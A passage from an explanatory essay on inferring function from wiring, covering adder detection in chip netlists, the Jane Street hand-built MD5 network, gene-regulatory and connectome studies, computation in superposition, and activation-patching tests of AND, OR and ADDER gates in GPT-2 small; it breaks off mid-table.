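One of these circuits, c6288, has 2,406 gates. The page *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier* shows that they form 240 full and half adders in a 15 × 16 grid. The grid has 15 rows because long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers produces 16 shifted rows of bits, and adding up 16 rows takes 15 rows of adders. Someone who understands one adder cell can therefore account for most of the circuit by finding the copies. But the page also mentions that people already knew c6288 was a multiplier, which is a strong reason to look for adders.

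Software can now find adders in much larger multipliers. In *GAMORA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) rewrote the netlists using only two-input AND gates, with NOTs on some connections. They then trained a graph neural network to label each gate from information about it and its neighbours. The network marks which gates output the XOR of three signals and which output the majority. An XOR and a majority with the same three inputs make a full adder.

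The team trained the network on small multipliers and tested it on larger ones. It labelled almost 100% of gates correctly in multipliers with a regular layout, and over 97% in Booth multipliers, which have a more complicated structure. Accuracy stayed above 92% after other software had rebuilt the multipliers from a library of 161 cell types. But a single wrong label can make the program miss an adder, as happened with one of the six adders in a 3-bit example.

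Wu and colleagues also tested the network with only the wiring, and its accuracy was always lower than when it knew where the NOTs were. It is easy to see why. Three AND gates can compute XOR as

NOT(a AND b) AND NOT(NOT a AND NOT b),

which means "not both and not neither". With the NOTs removed, the same three gates compute a AND b.

Language models can go further and write a readable description of a whole chip design. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, removed all names from a set of netlists and asked language models to rewrite them in the code that engineers use to design chips. In that code, "counter + 1" can replace a long chain of XOR and AND gates. An answer counted as a success only if a program proved it equivalent to the netlist and it used at least 60% fewer Boolean operators.

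Given the whole netlist at once, the models succeeded for 6 of 21 combinations of model and design. Splitting the netlist first raised this to 17. Each piece held all the logic that sets the next values of a group of related memory cells, and a separate agent rewrote it. Four other ways of splitting netlists led to no successes, even when the pieces were of similar size. A feedforward neural network has no memory cells to guide such a split.

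Efe and colleagues then hid the gate types in a circuit of only 43 gates by giving each type a false label, such as calling every AND gate an OR. An attacker could still tell which gates were of the same type. But even an attacker who knew how the defenders had processed the circuit, and who used random simulations to eliminate possibilities, would be left with 379 ways of assigning functions to the labels. A proof can't show which assignment is true, because it only shows that the rewritten code matches whichever one the attacker assumed. The true assignment gave the shortest code of the nine the team tried, but only by about as much as repeated runs differed from each other.

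### The Jane Street network

A network's weights and biases fully determine its behaviour, but it can still be very hard to work out from them what the network does. The trading firm Jane Street published a network with all its weights and biases as a puzzle and asked people to work out what it did. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input, including the example "vegetable dog". According to the firm's blog post, a solver called Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone must have designed the network by hand.

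The puzzle advised starting with the last two layers, which check whether 16 numbers equal 16 fixed targets. For each number v and its target x, three ReLU units receive v − x − 1, v − x and v − x + 1. The output unit combines them as

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1).

| v − x | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
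| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 − 2 + 2 = 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 − 10 + 6 = 0 |

For whole numbers, the total is 1 if v equals x and 0 otherwise. (If v were half a unit above x, the total would be 0.5.) The output unit adds the 16 totals and a bias of −15, so it outputs 1 only when all 16 numbers match. Alex could read the targets from the biases, but he still had to find out how the rest of the network turned a text into 16 numbers.

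The network had about 2,500 linear layers and, in Alex's first version of the problem, about 2 million nodes. He spent hours tracing connections through the rest of the network without finding a part he could read. He then translated the network into a system of equations and inequalities and ran a solver to search for an input that would make the network output 1, but the solver never finished.

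Next, he simplified the network. In about 1,500 layers, 80% of the nodes only copied a value from the layer before, so he merged each copy with its original. He also merged nodes that had identical inputs and weights. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum can never be negative outputs that sum unchanged, so he removed such units and passed their inputs straight to the next layer. These steps reduced the 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish.

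Alex then worked out the range of values each node could take. Many could only be 0 or 1, so he could restate the search as a logic problem with 200,000 true-or-false variables. After a day, a SAT solver had reduced these to 20,000 and could get no further. Many of the remaining nodes took only two values, like logic gates, but he still didn't know what they computed.

Alex made progress by thinking about the puzzle's designer. The puzzle had to have a solution, but searching for it had failed, so he suspected a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Hash functions, which turn text of any length into a scrambled number of fixed length, have this property. The layer widths also repeated a 48-layer pattern exactly 32 times. Alex asked ChatGPT whether any common hash functions use 32 blocks of computation, and concluded that nearly all do.

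The 32 repeats were a weaker clue than they seemed. The hash function turned out to be MD5, which is specified in 64 steps, so the repeats reflect how the designers laid out this network. Alex identified the function conclusively by feeding texts into the network and comparing the values in the second-to-last layer with several common hashes of the same texts, calculated with ordinary programs. Only MD5 matched. An MD5 hash has 128 bits, so even one match is extremely unlikely to be chance.

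Once he knew the function, Alex could label the network's parts. He recorded the values that MD5's variables take during a calculation and searched each of the 32 blocks for units with the same values. Some groups of units matched a variable exactly, and others held intermediate results.

He also used the labels to track down an error. For texts longer than 32 characters, the network produced an incorrect MD5 hash. MD5 uses the length of the text in bits, stored as several bytes, each between 0 and 255. A length of 384 should be stored as 128, 1, 0, 0, since 128 + 1 × 256 = 384, but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0. When a later part converted the 384 into eight bits, starting with the lowest, it produced 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The seven higher bits contribute 254, and the remaining 130 ended up in a position that should hold only 0 or 1. The designers hadn't known about the error. Describing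 the network as a circuit for MD5 is therefore correct only for texts of up to 32 characters.

Alex found the text by trying pairs of words, without reversing the hash. This was possible because the designers had chosen two lowercase English words separated by a space. A list of the 10,000 most common words had been too short, but a longer list contained both words.

The solvers' failure is weak evidence that the network was unreadable, because reversing MD5 is impractical even for programmers who can follow its published description line by line. The failed hours of tracing are better evidence, because they show that familiar parts can be hard to recognise even when every weight is a whole number. One such part was the adder for MD5's 32-bit numbers, which the designers built in about 20 layers by computing the carries in parallel. A 32-bit ripple-carry adder is a chain of 32 full adders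 whose longest path is 65 gates, so someone looking for that chain would have been looking for the wrong structure.

### Wiring diagrams in biology

Biologists often know which genes or neurons affect each other, but not how strongly or how each one combines its inputs. In *Network motifs*, Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) simulated several versions of the bi-fan, a pattern common in yeast and *E. coli* in which two genes both regulate the same two other genes. In one version, a target gene needed both regulators to switch it on, so the pattern worked as an AND gate. In another, either regulator was enough, so it worked as an OR gate. All the connections were activating in both versions, so a wiring diagram would look the same for both, even if it showed which connections activate and which inhibit. Similarly, a threshold unit with two inputs of weight 1 computes AND if its threshold is 2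 and OR if its threshold is 1.

Payne and Wagner (2015), in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, measured how common this ambiguity is in a simple model. Each of three genes is on or off, and a truth table with eight rows determines its next state. The three tables have 24 entries, so there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible networks, but only 104 wirings. Payne and Wagner defined a network's function by the stable states it reaches from particular starting states. Every wiring allowed at least 12 functions, and the median was 994. The fully connected wiring allowed 28,990 of the 32,399 possible functions, so knowing that a network has this wiring rules out only about a tenth of them. Nor does a network's function reliably identify its wiring, since 77% of the functions were possible with more than one wiring.

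General behaviour is easier to read off the wiring. *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* argues that feedback loops strongly affect how a network's starting states are divided among the states it ends up in. A biologist can therefore learn something from the loops about how stable a network is, but not which genes will be on.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete wiring and a known rule for every element are enough to work out a system's function. They used the MOS 6502, a processor found in early home computers. Other researchers had already mapped all 3,510 of its transistors from microscope images. A transistor follows a simple known rule, so the map was enough to simulate the chip perfectly and run three video games.

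Jonas and Kording then analysed the simulated chip as if it were a brain. When they disabled one transistor at a time, 1,565 of the removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and the other 385 stopped only one or two games. The transistors form general parts such as full adders, so it would be naive to conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". An earlier analysis of the wiring had sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups matched some real differences in use, such as storing or inverting values, but fell far short of explaining how the processor works. Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data isn't enough for understanding, even though it is enough for simulation.

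Knowing what a network is for can make its wiring far more useful. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled the neurons that fruit flies use to detect motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Besides the wiring, the map they used gave the number of synapses in each connection, which indicates its relative strength, and other data showed whether a connection excites or inhibits. This left only 734 unknown values, which the team set by training the model to detect motion in videos.

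The team trained 50 such models and compared their predictions with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the models correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to dark. They also identified the neurons known to detect the direction of movement. Models with the same map but random values for the unknowns predicted light and dark responses well and direction poorly. Models trained on the task without the detailed map predicted activity poorly. The good results therefore depended on both the detailed map and training on the task.

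All 50 models had the same map and had trained on the same task, but the function of one cell type still varied among them. In real flies, these cells detect upward motion. They preferred upward motion in one group of models, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The upward group had the lowest average error, 5.297, but the downward group was close behind with 5.316.

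Lappalainen and colleagues also tested artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained one network, copied its wiring into a second and trained the second on the same task. They then measured the correlation between the activity of matching units, where 1 means perfect agreement. When only 10% of the possible connections existed, the typical correlation was 0.85. With 80% of them, it fell to 0.38. If the second network also received rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. So wiring and a task can be enough to predict unit activity fairly well in a sparse network, but a nearly fully connected one also requires at least rough estimates of the weights.

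A fly's map also leaves out things that aren't connections. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports on an untrained simulation based on the map of the fly's brain and nerve cord, and traces its failures to the lack of an electrical synapse and of a living brain's ongoing activity.

### What a wiring diagram needs

To read a function from a wiring diagram, a researcher also needs the weights, the thresholds, the coding of the inputs and a hypothesis about what the network computes. The weights and thresholds are enough to calculate every output of a threshold unit, but which Boolean function it computes also depends on how the inputs are coded. A unit with three weights of 1 and a threshold of 1 computes OR if its inputs are 0 and 1. If the inputs are −1 and +1, as in Primozic's adder, the possible sums are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the same unit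 computes the majority.

The order of the bits matters as well. An adder that receives the lowest bit first computes 1 + 1 as 10000000 + 10000000 = 01000000. Someone who assumed the highest bit came first would read this as 128 + 128 = 64 and conclude that the network couldn't add.

A researcher with a hypothesis knows what to look for. Jonas and Kording suggest that someone might be able to find an adder in the processor if they understood binary numbers and could control the inputs and outputs of one part of the chip. Recognising a familiar design can help language models too. One model that Efe and colleagues tested recovered a public design for a serial port from its whole netlist in four of five attempts. After they changed the design's behaviour in four places, the model returned little more than a copy of the gates in all five attempts. But a smaller model that worked on the netlist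 in pieces, with a proof for each piece, recovered the changed design in all three runs, so recognition isn't always necessary.

The hypothesis also needs testing on inputs likely to break it, such as texts longer than 32 characters for the Jane Street network or long carry chains for an adder.

Alex had a short list of well-known hash functions to try. Nobody has such a list for the parts of a network trained on images or text, so researchers usually have to work out what the activations represent before they can guess what the network does with them.

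## Can gates be found among features spread over many neurons?

An activation is hardest to interpret when its unit helps to represent several features. This happens in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has units. Each feature has its own pattern of activity across several units, and the patterns overlap.

The smallest example stores two features in one number, f₁ − f₂. The number is 1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is. A ReLU unit applied to this number recovers f₁, and one applied to its negative recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are on, because the number is then 0, just as when neither is on. If each feature is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens about once in 10,000 inputs. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are rarely on.

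The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats storing features and computing new ones as separate problems. Gates belong to the problem of computing features, because the AND of two stored features is a new feature that some layer has to compute.

### ANDs on shared units

For two bits x and y, ReLU(x + y − 1) is exactly x AND y, as with the unit k in the small XOR network. Computing ten ANDs takes ten units if each AND has its own, but five are enough if the ANDs share units.

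Suppose a network has 20 inputs, grouped into ten pairs, and has to compute the AND of each pair. Five units form ten different pairs, so each pair of inputs can have a different pair of units as its code. Both inputs connect to both units of their code with a weight of 1, and every unit has a bias of −1. A later unit reads a pair's AND by checking whether the average output of the two units in its code is above 3/4.

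Let pair A use units 1 and 2, pair B units 1 and 3, pair C units 2 and 3, and pair D units 4 and 5.

| Inputs that are on | Outputs of units 1 to 5 | Reading for A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of A | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One of A, one of B | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One of A, one of D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of A, one of B | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
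| One each of A, B and C | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The signal for a true AND is 1, and the interference from overlapping codes is 0.5 as long as no more than two inputs are on, so all ten ANDs are correct. With three inputs on, interference can reach 1. In the fourth row the network wrongly reports B, and in the last row it reports three ANDs although none is true. Longer codes make the network more tolerant of overlap. If every code had six units and no two codes shared more than one, a single shared unit would add only 1/6 to a reading.

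Unit 1 adds up eight inputs, two from each of the four pairs that use it, and subtracts 1. Over all possible inputs it takes eight values, from 0 to 7, so it fails the two-valued test and doesn't look like a gate. It helps compute four ANDs, but a researcher who studied it alone would find none of them. Sharing units halves the number of hidden units but doubles the connections into them, from 20 to 40.

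### The codes in a trained network

The codes in this example were chosen by hand. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, by Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), looks for such codes in networks trained by gradient descent. They call the scheme feature channel coding, because the units in a code form a channel that brings together the inputs of one gate.

Their main example has 16 inputs, 16 hidden ReLU units and one output. The network had to learn an OR of eight ANDs, with the 16 variables paired at random:

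(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR (x₀ AND x₄) OR (x₅ AND x₁₂) OR (x₇ AND x₁₅) OR (x₈ AND x₁₀) OR (x₁ AND x₁₄).

It trained on 30,000 random inputs, about half of them true, with between two and six variables on in each. The raw table of first-layer weights looks like noise. Adler and colleagues put the columns of paired variables side by side and kept only the rows of hidden units with positive output weights. In each of these rows, the two variables of a pair had almost the same weight. The units where both weights are positive form the pair's code:

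| AND | Hidden units in its code (numbered from 0) |
|---|---|
| x₃ AND x₁₁ | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| x₉ AND x₁₃ | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| x₅ AND x₁₂ | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

The codes overlap, as in the hand-made example. Unit 6 belongs to all three codes, and unit 4 responds to four different ANDs. Six units receive positive weights from both x₃ and x₁₁. Only units 0 and 4 receive positive weights from both x₃ and x₄, which belong to different pairs, so the signal is much weaker when those two inputs are on.

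Units with negative output weights reduce this interference further. Unit 3 has positive weights from x₃ and x₄, so it is strongly active when both are on and pushes the output towards "false". Its weights from x₃ and x₁₁ have opposite signs and largely cancel, so it hardly interferes when x₃ AND x₁₁ is true. Adler and colleagues describe such units as essentially computing an XOR, because they respond when one variable of a pair is on without its partner. A single ReLU unit can't compute XOR, so it takes at least two to respond to either variable being on alone.

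The ANDs are also softer than the exact version. A unit computes ReLU(x + y − b), where b is learned. In ten networks trained on formulas of this kind, the first-layer bias of the units with positive output weights averaged −0.61. If both weights were 1, such a unit would output 0.39 for one active input and 1.39 for two. The network separates true from false by combining several units. In networks trained on a plain OR of all the inputs, the average bias was 0.008, as we would expect, since computing an OR doesn't require ignoring a single active input.

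### Recovering the formula from the weights

A procedure can find the pairs without using the formula. It takes the absolute value of every first-layer weight and finds, for each input's column, the other column that correlates with it most strongly. It then treats those two inputs as belonging to the same AND.

Absolute values are needed because paired inputs have matching weights in some units and opposite weights in others. Suppose the weights from x to four units are 2, −1, 2 and −1, and the weights from its partner to the same units are 2, −1, −2 and 1. The correlation between these lists is 0 because the agreement in the first two units cancels the disagreement in the last two. Taking absolute values makes both lists 2, 1, 2, 1, and the correlation becomes 1.

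Adler and colleagues tested the procedure on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and training set size. When there was roughly enough training data for the network itself to make few errors on new inputs, the procedure "was almost always able to reconstruct the entire formula correctly". With 16 inputs, a random guess at one variable's partner would be right one time in 15, so this success is strong evidence that the weights contain the pairs.

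The procedure relies on the researchers knowing in advance that the formula was an OR of two-variable ANDs and that each variable appeared exactly once. It therefore picks from the 2,027,025 ways to pair 16 variables. Without that knowledge, the candidates would be all 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ Boolean functions of 16 bits.

The formula a network implements can also differ from the one that defined its task. When the team trained networks on an AND of ORs, such as (x₃ OR x₁₁) AND (x₉ OR x₁₂) AND …, they expected the hidden units to compute the ORs. The codes instead matched an equivalent formula, NOT((NOT x₃ AND NOT x₁₁) OR (NOT x₉ AND NOT x₁₂) OR …). The hidden units detected pairs in which both variables were off, and negative output weights implemented the outer NOT.

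A harder test used a network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden units. Its task was to detect whether a string of bits contained four ones in a row, which is an OR of 125 four-input ANDs, one for each starting position. All the training and test inputs had six ones close together. Seventy units carried the codes, with about 13 units per position, and pairs of codes shared about 2.4 units on average. The team extracted the codes from the weights and used them to determine from the hidden activations which ANDs were true.

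| Average over 50 trained networks | Network | Extracted codes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a run of four when there is none | 0.71% | 6.82% |
| Misses a run of four | 1.65% | 7.66% |
| Finds exactly the right set of positions | Not trained to do this | 82.63% |

The network was trained only to answer yes or no, so finding the right positions more than four times out of five is good evidence that it represents the individual ANDs. But the extracted codes made several times as many yes-or-no errors as the network did, so they describe it incompletely. They left out the units with negative output weights, which probably explains some of the extra errors.

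### When the codes run out of room

None of these networks needed superposition. The first had 16 hidden units for eight ANDs, enough for each AND to have its own. So a unit that responds to several features doesn't show that a network has run out of units. Adler and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones, but they haven't tested this.

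To see what happens when hidden units are scarce, the team trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on ORs of four-variable ANDs. The number of ANDs, or clauses, ranged from 2 to 64. At all three network sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached the number of hidden units.

Their explanation is based on counting positive weights. A unit can belong to a clause's code if it has a positive output weight and positive weights from all four of the clause's variables. About half the units had positive output weights, and about half of the weights into those units were positive. With 32 hidden units and 32 inputs, there are 16 × 16 = 256 such positive weights. Each clause uses four of them per coding unit, so 32 clauses can have an average of 256/(32 × 4) = 2 coding units each. Error began when the average fell to somewhere between 1.5 and 2. With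 four clauses, a network with 64 hidden units had 14 coding units per clause, compared with about two expected from random signs.

The match between clauses and units may be partly an accident of the number of inputs. The formula gives (units × inputs)/(16 × clauses) coding units per clause. With 32 inputs, this falls to 2 when there are as many clauses as units, but with 64 inputs it would take twice as many clauses. The formula also ignores weights that serve two clauses at once. Adler and colleagues say this sharing matters much more for two-variable clauses, and that networks trained on those could handle many more clauses. They acknowledge that the networks in this test didn't really compute in superposition.

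Almost all of this work concerns networks with one hidden layer, whose inputs are known variables. The input distributions also matter. In the first example, the training inputs had between two and six ones. Only 23% of all 16-bit inputs do, so the codes are little evidence of what the network does with the rest. If the inputs were fully random, the formula would be true 90% of the time, and the network could do well by always answering "true".

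In first steps towards larger networks, the team tested a network with 32 hidden units on three outputs, each an OR of eight clauses. It got all three right for 95% of test inputs. With four outputs, which brought the number of clauses up to the number of hidden units, error rates rose to about a third. The team also scrambled the inputs with a fixed matrix before the first layer, as a language model's embedding does when it turns tokens into lists of numbers. The first-layer weights then looked random, but multiplying them by the same matrix recovered the codes. Nobody knows the matrix for a deeper layer in advance, because the earlier layers determine how it receives its features. Adler and colleagues propose working forwards one layer at a time, but they have no general method for doing so.

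### How many gates could fit?

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows theoretically how a layer with well-chosen weights can compute the AND of every pair of its inputs in superposition. Each unit connects to a random subset of inputs with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it responds when at least two of those inputs are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, a later layer averages all the units that connect to both. Other active inputs cause interference, but averaging keeps this interference small if few inputs are on at once.

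ANDs are enough to give every other gate. OR is x + y − (x AND y), and XOR is x + y − 2(x AND y). A full adder's carry, which also needs a three-input AND, is ab + ac + bc − 2abc, where ab means a AND b. A single layer can therefore replace a circuit several gates deep, but it may need ANDs with many inputs, and the required width grows exponentially with the circuit's depth.

Using one layer for each level of gates avoids this growth but lets errors build up. If x and y are each off by 0.1, x + y − 1 can be off by 0.2, and the next two levels can be off by 0.4 and 0.8. Hänni and colleagues therefore add a correction layer after each layer of gates to move the values back towards 0 and 1, as gates on a chip do automatically. With these corrections, a network with d units per layer can compute a circuit with about d¹·⁵ gates per layer, using twice as many layers as the circuit. With 10,000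 units per layer, that is about a million gates per layer.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every feature is a bit.
- Only a few of the circuit's gates are on in any layer, for any input considered.
- The circuit may go wrong on a tiny fraction of these inputs.
- The estimate leaves out factors that become unimportant only in very large networks.

The width needed also grows with the square of the number of active gates, which can matter a lot at realistic sizes. For a million gates of which ten can be on, the formula gives 10,000 × 10² units, or a million, which saves nothing. In their survey, Shi and colleagues make a similar point about the layer that computes all pairs. For a million inputs, the formula for its width contains a factor of about 25 billion. Keeping interference below 0.1 multiplies that factor by 100, to about 2.5 trillion, while there are only 500 billion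 pairs. Shi and colleagues also note that the argument for deep circuits is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

Ordinary binary arithmetic violates the assumption that few gates are on. When an adder receives random numbers, half of its sum bits are 1 on average. A network could still store many small adders together if it used only a few at a time, but the theory gives no reason to expect the gates within one active adder to share units efficiently.

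*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) calculates a limit on how much ANDs can share neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, it considers a network design that must be able to produce a given set of ANDs in any order, depending on its parameters. A million ANDs can be ordered in about 2^(18.5 million) ways, so the parameters must hold at least about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that takes 2.3 million parameters, or a square layer of about 1,500 units. If few features are on at once, storing which of a million are on takes far fewer units, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

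In general, the number of units has to grow a little faster than the square root of the number of ANDs. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit and give exact answers when at most two inputs are on. The lower bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter. It applies to a design that can be set to compute any list of ANDs, so a network for one particular list may need fewer units. This is why the layer that computes all pairs can be smaller.

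Adler and Shavit's networks handle nearly d² gates with d units, compared with d¹·⁵ for Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the difference to how the networks treat values between layers. Adler and Shavit set every value to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage, while Hänni and colleagues keep approximate values. Shi and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because the two results also concern different tasks and inputs.

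The number of dimensions needed also depends on how success is defined. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a single layer of threshold units that reads random overlapping patterns. They find that making the average number of wrong gates negligible can take more dimensions than making it very likely that every gate is right. This happens because gates share what they read, so their errors come in groups. In the five-unit example, one combination of inputs produced three false ANDs at once. Such combinations can be too rare to have much effect on how often every gate is right, yet produce enough errors to keep the average above a negligible level.

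### Does training lead to computation in superposition?

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. Braun and colleagues (2025) seemed to have an example where it did, in a network with 50 ReLU units trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. If the network used one unit per input, it could compute the ReLU of 50 inputs and would have to ignore the rest. The trained network's error was lower than this approach would give, so the researchers concluded that it was computing more functions than it had units.

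In a 2025 reply, *Compressed Computation Is (Probably) Not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues showed that a connection around the hidden layer had changed the network's target to the ReLU of each input plus a small mixture of the other inputs. The network could reduce its error by fitting the mixture, and without the mixture, the advantage disappeared. Shi and colleagues point out that this evidence comes from single training runs and that the full mechanism is still unexplained.

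Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the connection and changed how training measures error. Heimersheim also co-wrote the critical reply. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the inputs perfectly and ignored the other half. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well.

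The power to which errors are raised affects how training distributes them. Suppose one network gets three outputs right and is off by 1 on a fourth, while another is off by 1/2 on all four. Both have a total squared error of 1. With fourth powers, the totals are 1 and 1/4, so training favours spreading the error, which requires the inputs to share units. Every power above 2 that the researchers tried had this effect.

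The resulting network uses codes much like those of feature channel coding. Each input has a code of five to seven units, and each unit belongs to 10 to 12 codes. To test the codes, the researchers moved the activations that one input produced in its code units to the units of another input's code of the same length. The network's strongest output then switched to the other input in every case. They also rebuilt the network from its codes and only three numbers: one weight for units in a code, one for units outside it, and a scale for the output. Its error was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas ignoring half the inputs gave 28 times the error.

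This is good evidence that a trained network can compute more functions than it has units. But the functions are graded ReLUs, not gates, and the outputs are about 19% too small, which limits interference. The inputs were also sparse, with two of the 100 active on average, and the network had one hidden layer. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether deeper networks learn such codes or anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues. The trained examples that Shi and colleagues discuss are also small and shallow, so computation in superposition across many layers of gates is still mainly theoretical.

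### Gates that a network may not use

Marks reported in 2024 that a linear probe can often recover the XOR of two arbitrary features from a language model's activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fit to examples. Since XOR isn't a weighted sum of its inputs, the model might seem to have gates for huge numbers of XORs, including ones with no obvious use.

Hänni and colleagues offer another explanation. They proved that a wide enough layer of ReLU units with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of inputs available to a linear reading, as long as few inputs are on. Four units without biases are enough to show the idea:

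| x, y | ReLU(x + y) | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(−x + y) | ReLU(−x − y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two middle columns gives x XOR y. Subtracting that sum from the first column and halving the result gives x AND y. A random, untrained layer contains units with all four combinations of signs, so a suitable weighted sum of their outputs can compute either gate. Other active inputs add noise, which averages out over many units.

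A successful probe for an XOR therefore shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. Hänni and colleagues say their result could explain Marks's finding, but they don't show that it does. They apply the same caution to features in general, since even a direction that accounts for most of the variation in a layer's activations may play no part in later computation. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the probe's success comes from random weights alone. To find out whether the trained model uses the XOR, researchers would need to change it without changing the two original features.

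## Do large vision and language models contain gate-like parts?

Changing a signal inside a running model can show whether the model uses that signal and how it combines it with others. If two parts of a model feed a third, disabling them separately and then together has different effects depending on whether the third works like an AND, an OR or a plain sum. In language models, researchers often run such tests on attention heads. Each attention layer has several heads, which gather information from earlier words in different ways.

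### Corrupting and restoring

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends copying activations from one run of a model into another instead of setting them to zero. In its example, one run uses the clean prompt "The Colosseum is in" and the other uses the corrupted prompt "The Louvre is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so copying affects what the model computes about the landmark but not about the language or the type of sentence.

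In a corruption test, also called noising, the model runs on the clean prompt, but one component gets its activation from the corrupted run. If "Rome" becomes much less likely, the answer depended on that component. In a restoration test, also called denoising, the model runs on the corrupted prompt, but one component gets its activation from the clean run. If "Rome" becomes likely again, restoring that component was enough to recover the answer.

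Suppose components A and B feed C, and both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| How C combines A and B | C in clean run | C with one input clean, one corrupted | C in corrupted run | Corruption test finds | Restoration test finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | A and B | Neither |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Neither | A and B |
| Addition | 2 | 1 | 0 | A and B | A and B |

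Corrupting A gives C the same two inputs as restoring B, but the researcher compares the first result with the clean run and the second with the corrupted run. A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time will miss the inputs to an OR, because the other input is enough to keep it on. Only restoring them one at a time will miss the inputs to an AND, which needs both.

Language models contain parts that compensate for each other. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads supply the name, and when researchers disable them, backup heads take over. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, but the compensation is only partial. They cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a corruption test would still show the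 other 30%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and other recent papers treat a drop in a corruption test as a sign that a component is necessary. That inference is sound, but a component can be important even if corrupting it causes no drop. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 small for backup heads that an initial search misses. On its measure of incompleteness, where lower is better, the initial subnetwork scored 0.474 and a well-documented one from earlier work scored 0.300. Another method for choosing extra heads scored 0.181 but recovered the known backups poorly, so a good score doesn't prove a search has found the right parts.

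Some subnetworks have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the subnetworks that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then repeated the search on what was left and found almost nothing that could do the task. The search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many connections.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use both tests to sort a model's connections into three types of gate. They call the component at the start of a connection the sender and the one at the end the receiver.

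- In an AND gate, the receiver affects the output only if all its senders are present.
- In an OR gate, any one sender is enough.
- In an ADDER gate, each sender makes its own contribution, and the contributions add up.

(An ADDER gate is a plain sum and has nothing to do with the full adder.)

They first built a tiny transformer with known right answers. Two heads each output 1, and x is their sum. ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND, and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR. For the ADDER, they raised the second head's output to 1.5 and used ReLU(x), which gives 2.5 with both heads, 1 with only the first, 1.5 with only the second, and 0 with neither.

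In a real model, the method runs an automatic search twice, once with corruption and once with restoration. Each search produces a list of important connections. Connections only on the corruption list count as AND, those only on the restoration list count as OR, and those on both count as ADDER.

They did this with three existing search methods. The methods differ in how they treat an OR when they use corruption alone. A greedy search corrupts one connection at a time and leaves it corrupted if that has no effect, so it discards the first input to an OR that it tries and keeps the second. Its result therefore depends on the order of the search. A method that learns which connections to keep also tends to keep only one input, because a second would make the subnetwork larger without improving its answers. A faster method estimates the effect of each connection while all the others are intact,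 so it misses both inputs.

The experiments used GPT-2 small and three tasks:

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected answer | Change in corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
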